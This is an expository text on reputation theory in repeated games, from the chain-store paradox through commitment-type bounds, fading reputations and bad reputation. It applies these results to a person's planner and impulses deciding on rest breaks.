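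An impulse could leave a reputation behind. If a person's cravings for coffee have usually stopped at one cup, she may give in to the next one without much resistance, so that craving benefits from the restraint of the earlier ones. But tomorrow's craving can't give today's anything before today's has passed, so the payment *p* is zero and today's craving has no reason to stop at one cup to protect the reputation. The planner could reward it immediately, say with a biscuit, but that would change the payoffs of the current round and make the reputation unnecessary. Payment by a successor is the only route considered here that has no plausible counterpart in a mind. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies short-lived players who care about their successors. Such players would not need a payment, but an impulse of that kind is no longer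 indifferent to the future.

### Rewards and punishments across encounters

If a returning drive has some patience, the planner may be able to get more from it than simple cooperation. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) study a very patient player who faces a less patient one. The less patient player gives some probability to its opponent being locked into a fixed rule. To explain the difference in patience, they suggest imagining many identical opponents who take turns facing the very patient player. Each may come back every *N* rounds, like the drive that returned every *k*, or play *N* rounds in a row and leave, like a craving that lasts all afternoon.

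Against short-lived opponents in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, the best fixed action to be known for is cheating, since they will cheat anyway. Against an opponent with some patience, it is better to be known for tit-for-tat, which means repeating the opponent's last move. It is better still to be known for cooperating only half the time while punishing the opponent for anything less than steady cooperation. Celentani and colleagues assume that each player's intended action is switched to its opposite with a small probability ε. In every Nash equilibrium, the patient player then gets close to 2.5 − 2ε on the payoff scale used here, provided that the opponent is patient and the player is much more patient still. If ε is 5 per cent, that is 2.4. The opponent gets hardly more than it would if both always cheated.

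In the break game with slightly noisy signals, the same theorem would give the planner a payoff of about 2⅔. A lasting, patient impulse would wait every time but get its break only one time in three. Its average payoff would be 1, the same as with no breaks.

The result needs imperfect monitoring in which any signal that can follow one action by the less patient player can also follow its other actions. The patient player then sometimes punishes an opponent who cooperated and rewards one who cheated. These mistakes matter because they let the opponent find out what follows every signal, including the ones it tries to avoid. The signals must also reveal over time what the patient player is doing, whatever the opponent does.

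If players see actions perfectly, a threat that works is never carried out, so the opponent may never learn what the patient player would do. Celentani and colleagues construct an example in which each player gets 1, although each would get 2 from the outcome they both like best. The patient player cooperates in every round, while a public coin toss determines when the opponent cooperates. The opponent doesn't cooperate at other times, because that would move play to a phase that is worse for it. The patient player's record of cooperation doesn't help, because a player locked into cooperating would have the same record. The example works even when both discount factors are 0.99.

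A person's view of her own impulses is probably noisy enough to meet the monitoring condition. She may mistake a thoughtful pause for a distracted rest and cancel the afternoon break, or miss a real lapse and keep the break. The smaller the noise, the more patient the planner must be, because its mistakes become rarer and the drive takes longer to learn from them. The assumption that the drive is also patient is harder to justify. A tired spell that eases when breaks have been reliable is responding to the planner's record. But this result also requires the spell to wait in a round when it expects no break, so that a later spell of tiredness can get one.

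## How does a patient player build a reputation with a series of short-lived ones?

When everyone knows the planner's payoffs, the impulses learn nothing new about it from a record of kept breaks. Reputation theory assumes instead that the impulses give a small probability to the planner being of a kind that always sets aside the break. Each kept break is then evidence that the planner is of that kind, and a patient planner can use this to escape the equilibria in which it does badly.

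### The chain-store paradox

The theory grew out of a puzzle about shops. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper that he published in final form in 1978, imagined a chain with branches in a number of towns, say twenty. In each town in turn, one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or fight with ruinously low prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

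| | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | *a* | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain shares** | 0 | *b* |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | −1 | *b* − 1 |

Fighting lowers the chain's payoff in that town by 1, but keeping even one later rival out is worth more than 1, so we would expect the chain to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the payoffs. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, enters. A fight in the second-last town can't change what happens in the last, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights.

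By this logic, even a rival that had watched the chain fight nineteen times in a row should expect it to share the market in the twentieth town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attribute this odd result to common knowledge, since the rivals are so certain of the chain's motives, and of each other's certainty, that nothing they see can change their forecast. Selten did not expect well-informed people to play this way, and he thought limited rationality explained why.

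A known last round has the same effect in the break game. If the person's project will end after exactly a hundred bouts of tiredness, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is Ls every time.

The two 1982 papers, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, kept the players rational but made the rivals slightly unsure whom they were facing. In Kreps and Wilson's model, there is a small chance that the chain gains from a fight, perhaps because its owner enjoys being tough. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an ordinary chain always loses by fighting in any single town, but the rivals suspect that it might be following some "simple behavioral rule". Economists now use the term "commitment type" for a long-lived player that follows a fixed rule whatever happens, and "normal type" for one with the ordinary payoffs. The long-lived player's reputation is the probability that others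 assign to its being a commitment type.

Suppose *b* is ½ and the rivals initially believe there is a one in ten chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it always fights. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than ½. While four or more rivals remain, even a normal chain would fight often enough to deter entry, because sharing the market once would expose it as normal and bring in everyone else. With twenty rivals, the first seventeen therefore stay out. When three are left, a normal chain would fight only one time in three. The total chance of a fight, counting both types, is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓, or 0.4, so the next rival enters. If the chain does fight, its reputation for toughness rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or ¼, which is just enough to make the following rival indifferent between entering and staying out.

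This is close to how Selten thought people would really play, acting tough in the early towns and compromising near the end. In a longer game, a much smaller doubt is enough to keep rivals out early on. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough and *b* = ½, rivals stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

Kreps and Wilson also give a shorter argument that only a few rivals can have any chance of entering before the chain's reputation deters the others, however many towns there are. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*, so if a fight follows, the chain's reputation rises by a factor of at least 1/*b*. With *b* = ½, it at least doubles. The reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it can rise this way only a few times.

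Their result also holds if a single rival keeps coming back, provided everyone knows that rival's payoffs. If the chain is also unsure of the rival's payoffs, both have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes a war of attrition. Each keeps fighting at a loss, with a small chance of giving in each time, hoping the other will give in first. A craving that returns daily and might be the kind that never relents would put the planner in that position.

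The 1982 results depend on which commitment type the rivals consider possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, points out that a small chance that the chain always shares the market would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, with two or more long-lived players, a suitably chosen commitment type can support almost any outcome that everyone prefers to a one-round equilibrium. A general theory of reputation had to allow for many possible types at once, and working out every equilibrium of such a game was not feasible.

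### Counting the impulses that doubt

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) establishes a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff. It assumes that the short-lived opponents see all earlier play and give some positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg action, the single action to which the long-lived player would most like to commit. In every Nash equilibrium, the normal type then gets at least an amount that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

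In the break game, the Stackelberg action is H and the Stackelberg payoff is 2. Suppose the impulses initially assign probability 0.01 to the planner being a committed type that always sets aside the break, and 0.99 to the planner being the normal type with the payoffs in the table. Suppose also that the normal planner imitates the committed type and sets aside every break.

Let μ be the planner's reputation when a round begins, and let *p* be the probability that the current impulse gives to H, counting both types. After H, Bayes' rule gives a new reputation of

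$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{p},$$

because the committed type was certain to play H. An impulse may rest at once only if *p* is at most ½. Each time an impulse doubts the planner that much and the break comes anyway, the planner's reputation at least doubles. In other rounds it rises by less or stays where it is, but it never falls.

Starting from 0.01, six doublings take the reputation to at least 0.64. Since the committed type alone then makes H more likely than not, every later impulse waits. No more than six impulses can ever rest at once against a planner that always sets aside the break. In those rounds the planner gets 0, and in all the others it gets 2. The worst case is that the six bad rounds come first, when they weigh most, so the planner's payoff is at least

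$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=6}^{\infty}2\delta^{t}=2\delta^{6}.$$

This guarantee is 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.06 at δ = 0.9. The planner can always get 1 by working through every time, so the guarantee adds little at δ = 0.9 and nothing below about 0.89.

For other games, let *q* be a level of confidence above which the short-lived player responds as if it were certain of the Stackelberg action. If *u*\* is the Stackelberg payoff and *u*₀ is the least the long-lived player can get in a round while playing that action, its payoff *U* for the whole game satisfies

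$$U\ \ge\ (1-\delta^{K})\,u_0+\delta^{K}u^{*},\qquad K\le\frac{\log\mu}{\log q},$$

where μ is now the initial reputation and *K* is the greatest possible number of bad rounds. Because *K* doesn't depend on δ, a more patient player faces the same number of bad rounds, and each of them matters less.

A smaller initial doubt weakens the guarantee, but only slowly. If the impulses' initial doubt is one in a million, nineteen doublings are enough to win them over. The planner is then guaranteed at least 1.65 at δ = 0.99, but only 0.27 at δ = 0.9. For any fixed δ, the guarantee approaches zero as the initial doubt does.

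The same count resolves the version of the break game with a known end. Over a hundred rounds without discounting, a planner that always sets aside the break loses at most six and averages at least 1.88 per round, compared with exactly 1 without the doubt.

### Why no equilibrium escapes the bound

The proof doesn't require knowing what the normal planner actually does. The planner could set aside every break, which would give it a payoff of at least 2δ⁶. Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium can't be lower, because it would then switch to that strategy.

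This rules out the equilibrium in which every impulse expects the planner to work through and the planner does so. If the normal planner followed that pattern, only the committed type would ever set aside a break, so a single break would convince all later impulses that they were facing the committed type. By giving up 1 in the first round, the planner could get at least 2 in every later round. This is worth doing whenever δ is above one half, so the pattern is then not an equilibrium. Manea describes the 1989 theorem as overturning the folk theorem for such games, under which a patient planner could end up with anything from 1 to 2.

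Kreps and Wilson needed an extra assumption here. Their tough chain still chooses what to do, and in some equilibria it doesn't fight because rivals would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They excluded these equilibria by requiring that fighting never lower a chain's reputation. A commitment type in the 1989 sense instead plays H after every history, so a record of only kept breaks always has positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines what the impulses believe after seeing it.

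The impulses may also believe in many other types, such as a planner who always works through or one who sets aside breaks only on odd-numbered days. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the bound depends only on the probability of the type that the planner imitates, even if the impulses give more weight to some "quite crazy types". The players also don't have to be in a full equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that the impulses need only respond optimally to some possible strategy of the normal planner, while the planner responds optimally to them.

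A planner can benefit from the bound without improving its reputation. In one equilibrium, the normal planner sets aside every break, just as the committed type would. The impulses therefore learn nothing about which type they face, and the planner's reputation stays at 0.01. The impulses still wait, because they expect the break from both types. Wolitzky notes that always taking the Stackelberg action may convince others that the player will take it without convincing them that the player is committed to it.

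Levine and Fudenberg caution that the count can fail in games whose players do not move simultaneously. It works because, even when an impulse rests at once, later impulses see that the planner had set aside the break. If nobody could tell what the planner would have done unless an impulse had waited, a distrustful impulse would produce no evidence, and distrust could last indefinitely.

### Noisy signs

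Suppose later impulses see only a rough sign of what the planner did, such as how fresh the person feels an hour afterwards. The sign is good two times in three after a real break and one time in three otherwise. Even a planner that always provides a real break will sometimes produce a bad sign, which lowers its reputation, so we can't simply count doublings.

Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to such cases in 1992, using the theory of martingales, which describes how beliefs drift as evidence comes in. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter proof based on relative entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how bad a forecast is. If *p* now stands for the true probabilities of the possible signs and *q* for the forecast probabilities, the relative entropy is

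$$d(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x}p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} ,$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the forecast is exactly right and grows as the forecast gives less probability to what really tends to happen.

Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof in three steps. The first limits how far the impulses' forecast of a whole sequence of signs can be from the truth. The impulses give probability μ to the committed type, so they must give any sequence at least μ times its probability under a committed planner. The ratio of true to forecast probability is therefore at most 1/μ, and the relative entropy of the whole forecast is at most −log μ, which is about 4.6 for μ = 0.01.

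The second step splits this total into rounds. By what information theorists call the chain rule, the error in forecasting a sequence is the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each sign from the ones before it. If the planner always plays H,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}E\big[d(\hat p\,\|\,p_t)\big]\ \le\ -\log\mu ,$$

where *p̂* is the true distribution of signs after H, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the forecast of the impulse in round *t*, and *E* is the average over all the ways the signs might turn out. So all the impulses together, however many there are, can make an expected total error of no more than 4.6.

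When observation is exact, an impulse that gives H a probability of ½ or less has an error of at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives about 6.6, which is consistent with the six doublings.

The last step turns errors into payoffs. Let *v*(ε) be the least that the planner can get in a round by playing H against an impulse whose error is at most ε. With exact observation, *v* is 2 as long as ε is below log 2, and 0 from there on. The errors will vary from round to round, though, and the inequality limits only their average. Mailath and Samuelson therefore replace *v* with *w*, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. In this case *w* is a straight line that falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = log 2, and then stays at 0. The planner's equilibrium payoff satisfies

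$$U\ \ge\ w\big(-(1-\delta)\log\mu\big).$$

The factor 1 − δ is the weight of the first round, which counts the most, so multiplying the total error by it overstates the harm, if anything. At δ = 0.99 and μ = 0.01, the quantity in brackets is 0.046, and the guarantee is 2 × (1 − 0.046/0.693), or about 1.87. This is slightly below the 1.88 from the direct count because the guarantee gives every bad round the weight of the first and allows 6.6 of them instead of six.

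This inequality also covers the noisy case, where only the prediction error from each doubting impulse changes. An impulse that thinks H has an even chance expects a good sign half the time, but the true frequency after H is two thirds. The relative entropy between the two is only about 0.057, so the same total error of 4.6 could be spread over about 81 doubting impulses. At δ = 0.99, the guarantee drops to 0.37, which is useless because the planner can get 1 without any reputation. At δ = 0.999, it is 1.84.

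Compared with what the planner could achieve if the impulses knew its motives, 1.84 is a large gain. With signs this noisy and no doubt about its type, Mailath and Samuelson report, the planner works through in every round however patient it is. A short calculation shows why trust can't pay. Skipping a break gains the planner 1 and raises the chance of a bad sign from one third to two thirds. To deter skipping, a bad sign would have to cost the planner at least 3 in lost trust. But an honest planner also produces a bad sign one time in three, so it would lose 1 per round on average, and its payoff of 2 would shrink to 1. A reputation avoids this expense because impulses that come to believe in the committed type ignore the occasional bad sign. (Noise eventually wears such a reputation away, but the bound measures payoffs from the first round, and a patient planner can collect most of its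 gain before then.)

### A type that sometimes skips

A commitment type can also randomize with fixed odds. Suppose the impulses give some probability to a planner that sets aside the break each round with probability two thirds. An impulse that believed it faced this type would wait, since two thirds is more than the one half it needs. The planner would then get 2 in two thirds of the rounds and 3 in the rest, an average of 2⅓.

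A normal planner can imitate this type by using the same odds. As δ approaches 1, its guaranteed payoff approaches 2⅓, which is more than the cap of 2 that applies when everyone knows its motives. The proof of that cap relies on an impulse resting at once if the planner is certain to skip the break. If the planner's reputation is good enough, an impulse may wait even when a normal planner would be certain to skip, because the impulse thinks it is probably facing the other type. Later impulses also have no reason to punish a skipped break, since the type they believe in skips one break in three.

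This reputation takes longer to build because a probability of two thirds is harder to distinguish from one half than a perfect record is. The relative entropy is again 0.057, even though the impulses see exactly what the planner did. The table shows the payoffs that Gossner's method guarantees when the type in question has an initial probability of 0.01, and any guarantee below 1 is of no use to the planner.

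| δ | Always H, seen exactly | Always H, noisy signs | H two times in three, seen exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 | 2.17 |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

The guarantee for the randomising type exceeds 2 only when δ is above about 0.998. Types that set aside the break just over half the time would push the limit towards 2.5, the most the planner could get by committing to a lottery, but building the reputation could take far too long. With odds of 51 to 49, the total error would allow for about 23,000 doubting impulses, or more than twelve years' worth at five bouts of tiredness a day.

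### What the planner actually does

A lower bound on the planner's payoff does not imply that the planner will set aside every break. In some equilibria that satisfy the bound, the planner behaves very differently.

Suppose δ = 0.9, the type that always plays H has an initial probability of 0.01, and the normal planner works through in the first round. The first impulse expects this and rests at once, and everyone then knows that the planner is normal. Play moves to the lottery arrangement described earlier, in which each skipped break risks ending all trust. This arrangement is worth 2 to the planner, so the whole game is worth 1.9.

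The planner could instead set aside the first break and be taken for the committed type. It would get 0 in that round, and its best option afterwards would be to use the reputation at once for a payoff of 3, then fall back on the lottery arrangement. This comes to 1.89, slightly less than it would get by never building the reputation, so the planner gives the reputation up in the first round. But because it could build one, it won't accept any arrangement with a payoff much below 2.

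Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, measure how often the long-lived player takes the Stackelberg action by adding up the discounted weights, (1 − δ)δ<sup>t</sup>, of the rounds in which it does so. They prove that, for a very patient player, this frequency can be anything from 1 down to a minimum that depends on the stage game. The minimum is the lowest frequency at which the short-lived players can respond optimally in every round while the long-lived player gets at least its Stackelberg payoff on average.

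In the break game, real breaks must happen in at least one third of the rounds, by weight, for the planner to average 2. The planner does best per break by setting aside the break half the time while the impulse waits, which is worth 2.5 per round on average. It can give these rounds two thirds of the weight and rounds of Ls, worth 1 each, the other third, and still average 2. Real breaks then make up half of that two thirds, or one third of all rounds by weight. The lottery arrangement has exactly these proportions.

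A patient planner therefore gets about 2 in every equilibrium, but the impulses' payoffs vary widely. If the planner always sets aside the break, each impulse gets 3. In the worst equilibrium for the impulses, they average about 1.33, not much more than the 1 they would get with no trust. Someone whose tiredness responds to her record of breaks could average a good amount of undivided work and still rarely rest properly.

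Li and Pei also show that making the short-lived player's safe option more attractive can improve the long-lived player's behaviour. Their example is a subsidy for customers who buy a firm's low-end product. In the break game, suppose a more entertaining phone adds half a point to the impulse's payoff from resting at once. The impulse now waits only if the chance of a break is at least three quarters. By their formula, the minimum frequency of breaks rises from one third to three fifths, because the planner has to offer breaks more reliably to be trusted. If the phone added more than one point, the impulse would never wait, and the planner would have no reason to offer breaks.

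### What a commitment type could be inside a person

The theory applies to a mind only if the impulses could mistake the planner for something else, most obviously a fixed habit. Some people stop for tea at three even when they have a deadline or have already rested. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's description of a rule under which "past behavior is repeated when similar circumstances arise", although they were writing about firms.

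A strong taste could also make a person act like a commitment type, one that always plays H. Mailath and Samuelson show that such a type can be modeled as a player who gets a payoff of 1 whenever it plays H and 0 otherwise, whatever anyone else does. A person who loves her afternoon walk comes close, but preferring the walk to an hour's work on a given day isn't enough. She might still skip it if later impulses would behave better as a result, which a true commitment type would never do.

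Real habits have lapses. In the simplest version of the theory, impulses see exactly what happens and the only committed type they consider possible never skips a break, so one missed break destroys the planner's reputation for good. A type that keeps to its break nineteen times in twenty is a better model of a habit, and with it one lapse does only modest damage. By Gossner's method, such a type with an initial probability of 0.01 allows for about nine doubting impulses instead of six or seven. The planner's guarantee at δ = 0.99 is 1.86, almost the same as before.

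The person needn't actually have the habit, since only the impulses' doubt matters. For an urge with no literal beliefs, a probability of 0.01 would have to represent how the urge responds to experience. It might start at full strength, for example, and ease after a handful of unexpected breaks. Assuming that one part of a mind is unsure about another is in some ways less strange than assuming what Selten's argument requires, which is that every rival knows the chain's motives, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that rivals may stay out even if all of them know the chain is normal, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Few people would say that a craving has views about what other cravings know, so it is safer to base the analogy on simple doubt about the planner.

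The theory fixes the planner's type before the first round, so a normal planner who imitates the committed type for years remains normal and can still skip a break whenever that benefits her. It leaves out the possibility that, in a person, years of taking breaks at three o'clock may produce the very habit that the planner was imitating. She would then no longer be choosing the break each day, and the beliefs that the model assigns to her impulses would be correct about her type as well as her behaviour.

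## When does a reputation fade, fail to form or do harm?

Gossner's guarantee applies to the planner's payoff counted from the first round and doesn't determine what the impulses believe after many rounds. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, final version 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that if opponents see only noisy signs of what a normal long-lived player does, they almost surely learn in the end that it is normal, so its reputation converges to zero.

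### How noise wears a reputation down

The theorem assumes that every sign is possible after every action, so no single sign proves a lapse, and that an observer can work out which action the planner has been taking from how often each sign appears over many rounds. The noisy signs used earlier, which are right two times in three, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the impulses have only one best response to the committed type, and that this response and the committed action do not form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The break game meets these conditions too, because impulses wait for a planner that always plays H, and a normal planner facing an impulse that waits would rather work through.

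The reason is easiest to see when everyone's behaviour depends only on the planner's current reputation. Suppose a normal planner were certain to set aside the next break. Both types would act alike, so the sign would carry no information about the planner's type, and later impulses would behave the same way after a good sign as after a bad one. But then the planner could skip the break and lose nothing. In any equilibrium of this kind, the normal planner must therefore skip with some probability in every round, and each sign reveals a little about the planner's type.

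A reputation can fade very slowly. For example, if a normal planner skips one break in ten and the impulses know this, a bad sign lowers a reputation of 0.5 to about 0.48 and a good sign raises it to about 0.51. Over time the falls outweigh the rises, and the odds that the planner is committed typically halve about every 280 rounds, or eight weeks at five bouts of tiredness a day.

The full proof covers every Nash equilibrium. The impulses' best forecast of tomorrow's reputation is always today's, and a quantity with that property that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle down. Once it has, new signs hardly move it. Cripps and colleagues show that, in the notation of the break game, this means

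$$\mu_t(1-\mu_t)(1-a_t)\to 0 ,$$

where μ<sub>t</sub> is the planner's reputation in round *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the probability with which the impulses expect a normal planner to set aside the break. Either the impulses become sure of the planner's type, or they come to expect the same behaviour from both types.

A normal planner's reputation almost surely cannot settle above zero. Suppose it did, with the impulses expecting breaks from both the normal and the committed type. They would wait, and keep waiting for a long time whatever signs they saw. The planner sees the same signs, so it can work this out. Skipping a break would bring it 1 now, and any loss of trust would come too late to matter much. By the bound in Mailath and Samuelson's version of the proof, about 640 rounds of assured trust are enough to make skipping worthwhile at δ = 0.99. A normal planner would therefore skip,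 and impulses that understood its motives would not expect breaks from it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument would fail if the impulses became certain that the planner is committed, but Bayes' rule almost surely prevents this when the planner is normal.

If impulses observe exactly what happened, a reputation for never skipping the break can last for ever, because a single skip exposes the planner at once. But if the committed type sometimes skips, what the impulses see is only a noisy sign of the type, and the theorem applies. A reputation for taking the break nineteen times in twenty therefore fades even when every impulse knows exactly what happened. The theorem does not apply to a type that sets aside the break exactly half the time, because the impulse is then indifferent between waiting and resting at once. A normal planner who is patient enough can behave like that type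 for ever if signs are clear enough.

These results are consistent with the payoff guarantee, which fixes the initial reputation and lets δ approach 1, whereas the theorem on fading fixes δ and lets time run. At δ = 0.999, the rounds after the five-thousandth together have less than 1 per cent of the weight, so the planner can collect nearly all of its payoff before its reputation fails. With the noisy signs above, the guarantee at that δ stays above 1, the payoff without any trust, until the reputation drops to about one in two trillion. At δ = 0.99, it is above 1 only while the reputation exceeds about 6 per cent.

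For the same example, Mailath and Samuelson report equilibria that are worth more than 1¾ to a sufficiently patient player at the outset, but in which play almost certainly ends up at Ls in every round. A run of lucky signs can revive trust for a while, but such runs become less and less likely.

The theorem affects the impulses more than the planner. Early impulses wait and often get a real break, while late ones get no break and have no reason to expect one. Cripps and colleagues note that short-lived players may therefore care about when their turn comes. If we interpret the game as a model of one person, it describes someone whose schedule of breaks works well for a year or two and then decays without any particular lapse causing it.

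Evidence unrelated to breaks can also reveal the planner's type. The impulses might see exactly which breaks happen and also get, in every round, an independent hint about the type that is right more often than not. They will eventually learn the type however the planner behaves, but Mailath and Samuelson, drawing on work by Hu and by Wiseman, show that a patient planner can still benefit from a reputation. If the impulses are nearly sure that the planner is normal and expect it to skip, an actual break raises its reputation sharply. When the hints are right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient planner is assured of a payoff of about 1.77. At 70 per cent the figure is barely above 1, and more accurate hints make the guarantee useless in practice.

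### Distrust that leaves no evidence

A reputation can also fail to form. In the purchase game, a customer decides whether to buy, and then the firm decides whether to make an effort. If the customer doesn't buy, both get 0. If the customer buys and the firm makes the effort, both get 1. If the customer buys and the firm makes no effort, the firm gets 2 and the customer gets −1. Later customers learn what the firm did only if an earlier customer bought.

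The break game takes this form if the question of a break arises only when the impulse waits. An impulse that reaches for the phone at once has then settled the matter for that round:

| | Planner | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| **Impulse rests at once** | 1 | 1 |
| **Impulse waits, planner sets aside the break** | 2 | 3 |
| **Impulse waits, planner works through** | 3 | 0 |

The impulse now waits if it thinks the chance of a break is at least one third. Suppose the planner is committed with probability 0.01 and the impulses expect a normal planner to work through. The chance of a break is then 0.01, so the first impulse rests at once. Later impulses see nothing that would change this estimate, so they do the same. The planner gets 1 in every round, however patient it is and however willing it would have been to prove itself. Mailath and Samuelson cite Fudenberg and Levine's result that such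 an outcome survives in the purchase game even if players must choose sensibly at points that play never reaches.

The earlier argument relied on doubting impulses making forecasting errors, and only a limited number of these errors could occur. Here a doubting impulse makes no such error, because it correctly forecasts that later impulses will see a distracted rest. Its mistaken belief about what the planner would have done is never tested against evidence.

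When rivals stay out of the chain store's market, they also don't see how the chain would have responded to entry, but this does the chain no harm because it wants them to stay out. In the purchase game, the long-lived player's behavior stays hidden when customers don't buy, which is the outcome that player is trying to escape.

A few accidents would be enough for the planner to build a reputation. Suppose one impulse in twenty has to wait regardless of what it expects, perhaps because the phone's battery is dead, and the planner always sets aside the break when it can. If the impulse gave the break a chance of one third or less and the break arrives, the planner's reputation at least triples. Four such breaks raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.81. This takes about eighty rounds on average, and at δ = 0.99 the planner's payoff is roughly 1.5.

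One interpretation is that someone who gives in to tiredness as soon as it arrives may never find out whether she would have kept her promise of a proper break. Her urges would be responding to a lack of evidence, and making a better resolution would not change that unless something made her wait.

### The mechanic who avoids needed repairs

In the purchase game, the bad outcome is one equilibrium among several. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of a relationship.

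A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom comes once. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. He and the motorist each get *u* if he does the right repair and −*w* if he does the wrong one, where *w* is larger than *u*. If the motorist stays away, both get 0. Their interests coincide, and if motorists have no doubts about him, there is an equilibrium in which they always hire him and he always does the right repair.

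Now suppose motorists give a small probability to a dishonest mechanic who replaces every engine. They see which repairs he has done in the past but not which ones the cars needed. Take *u* = 1, *w* = 2 and an initial probability of dishonesty of 0.01. As long as an honest mechanic always does the right repair, each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest, because a dishonest mechanic always fits one and an honest mechanic does so half the time. A single tune-up proves that he is honest. Motorists are willing to hire him if the probability of dishonesty is at most two thirds. It is about 56 per cent after seven new engines in a row and 72 per cent after eight, so after the eighth they never hire him again.

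Suppose the mechanic has fitted seven engines in a row and the eighth car also needs one. If he replaces the engine, he gets 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 now but proves that he is honest, and if motorists then always hire him, he gets 1 in every later round. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, gives the general condition for preferring the useless tune-up, which is

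$$\delta>\frac{u+w}{2u+w},$$

or δ above three quarters with these payoffs.

The eighth motorist can foresee that even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever her car needs, and so be wrong half the time. A visit is therefore worth −½ to her on average whether the mechanic is honest or dishonest, so she stays away. But then a seventh engine replacement in a row is enough to end the mechanic's business, and an honest mechanic will do a useless tune-up on the seventh car to avoid that. The seventh motorist foresees this too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, who never comes in, although the chance that the mechanic is dishonest is only one in a hundred.

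The argument is short because it assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, the mechanic gets occasional work in some equilibria, but Wolitzky reports that his payoff still goes to zero as δ approaches 1. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable if everyone involved has long-run objectives. A motorist who expected to return would have some reason to risk a wrong repair for what she might learn about the mechanic.

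*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features that produce this result in other games. The short-lived players can decline to take part, and when they do, nobody learns what the long-lived player would have done. They take part only if some "friendly" action, such as doing the right repair, is likely enough. Every friendly action has some chance of producing a bad sign, such as a new engine, that a bad type would also produce. Finally, the long-lived player can make the bad sign less likely by doing something the short-lived players dislike, such as the useless tune-up. The paper calls such an action a temptation.

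Letting motorists learn how earlier repairs turned out doesn't remove the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The possibility that the mechanic is committed to honesty doesn't help much either, unless motorists think it quite likely. With the payoffs above, they always hire him if the probability of that type exceeds one third. But Wolitzky explains that when both committed types are rare, the honest type must be far more common than the dishonest one to make a difference. A reputation for honesty doesn't help a mechanic when replacing one more engine would make motorists stop hiring him.

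The counterpart in the mind has to be constructed, and this example is an interpretation. Suppose that some bouts of tiredness are real fatigue, which calls for rest, and others are boredom, which a change of task would relieve. The planner can tell them apart but the impulses can't, and they suspect that the planner might be a taskmaster that never allows rest. If the planner correctly responded to several bouts of boredom in a row by ordering a new task, it would look more like a taskmaster. To keep the impulses' trust, it would start ordering rest for boredom as well. Impulses that expected this would have no reason to wait for the planner's judgement and would take their distracted rest at once, so the planner would lose its influence by trying to look kind.

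This case requires a planner that wants the impulse to do well in the current round, as it does in Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model but not in the break game. The impulses must also be uncertain whether earlier responses were right. People can often feel whether a rest helped, but hardly ever perfectly, so this ability alone doesn't rule the case out.

### Types that change

Reputations fade because the impulses stop being uncertain about the long-lived player's type. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs a mechanism by which uncertainty is "continually replenished". The simplest is to let the long-lived player's type change without anyone else noticing.

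Mailath and Samuelson adapt a 2006 model of this kind by Phelan to their product-choice game, with exact observation. In the break game, a new planner, either committed or normal, takes over after each round with some small probability. If that probability is 5 per cent and one new planner in five is committed, the reputation just after a skipped break is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, because everyone knows that the planner was normal but it may have changed since. In the equilibrium they construct, a normal planner sets aside breaks just often enough that each impulse faces an even chance of a break. Every kept break raises the reputation, almost threefold at first and by a factor of about two later, from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.07, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.51. Once the reputation passes one half, a normal planner is certain to skip the break, and the reputation returns to 0.01.

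The planner does well in this cycle. At δ = 0.99, the first impulse after a skipped break waits with a probability of about 0.47, and all later ones wait. The cycle is worth about 1.94 to a normal planner just after a skip and 2 at every other point. The impulses do less well, since a break they wait for is roughly as likely to be skipped as kept, and a long record of kept breaks doesn't make the next one more likely to be kept.

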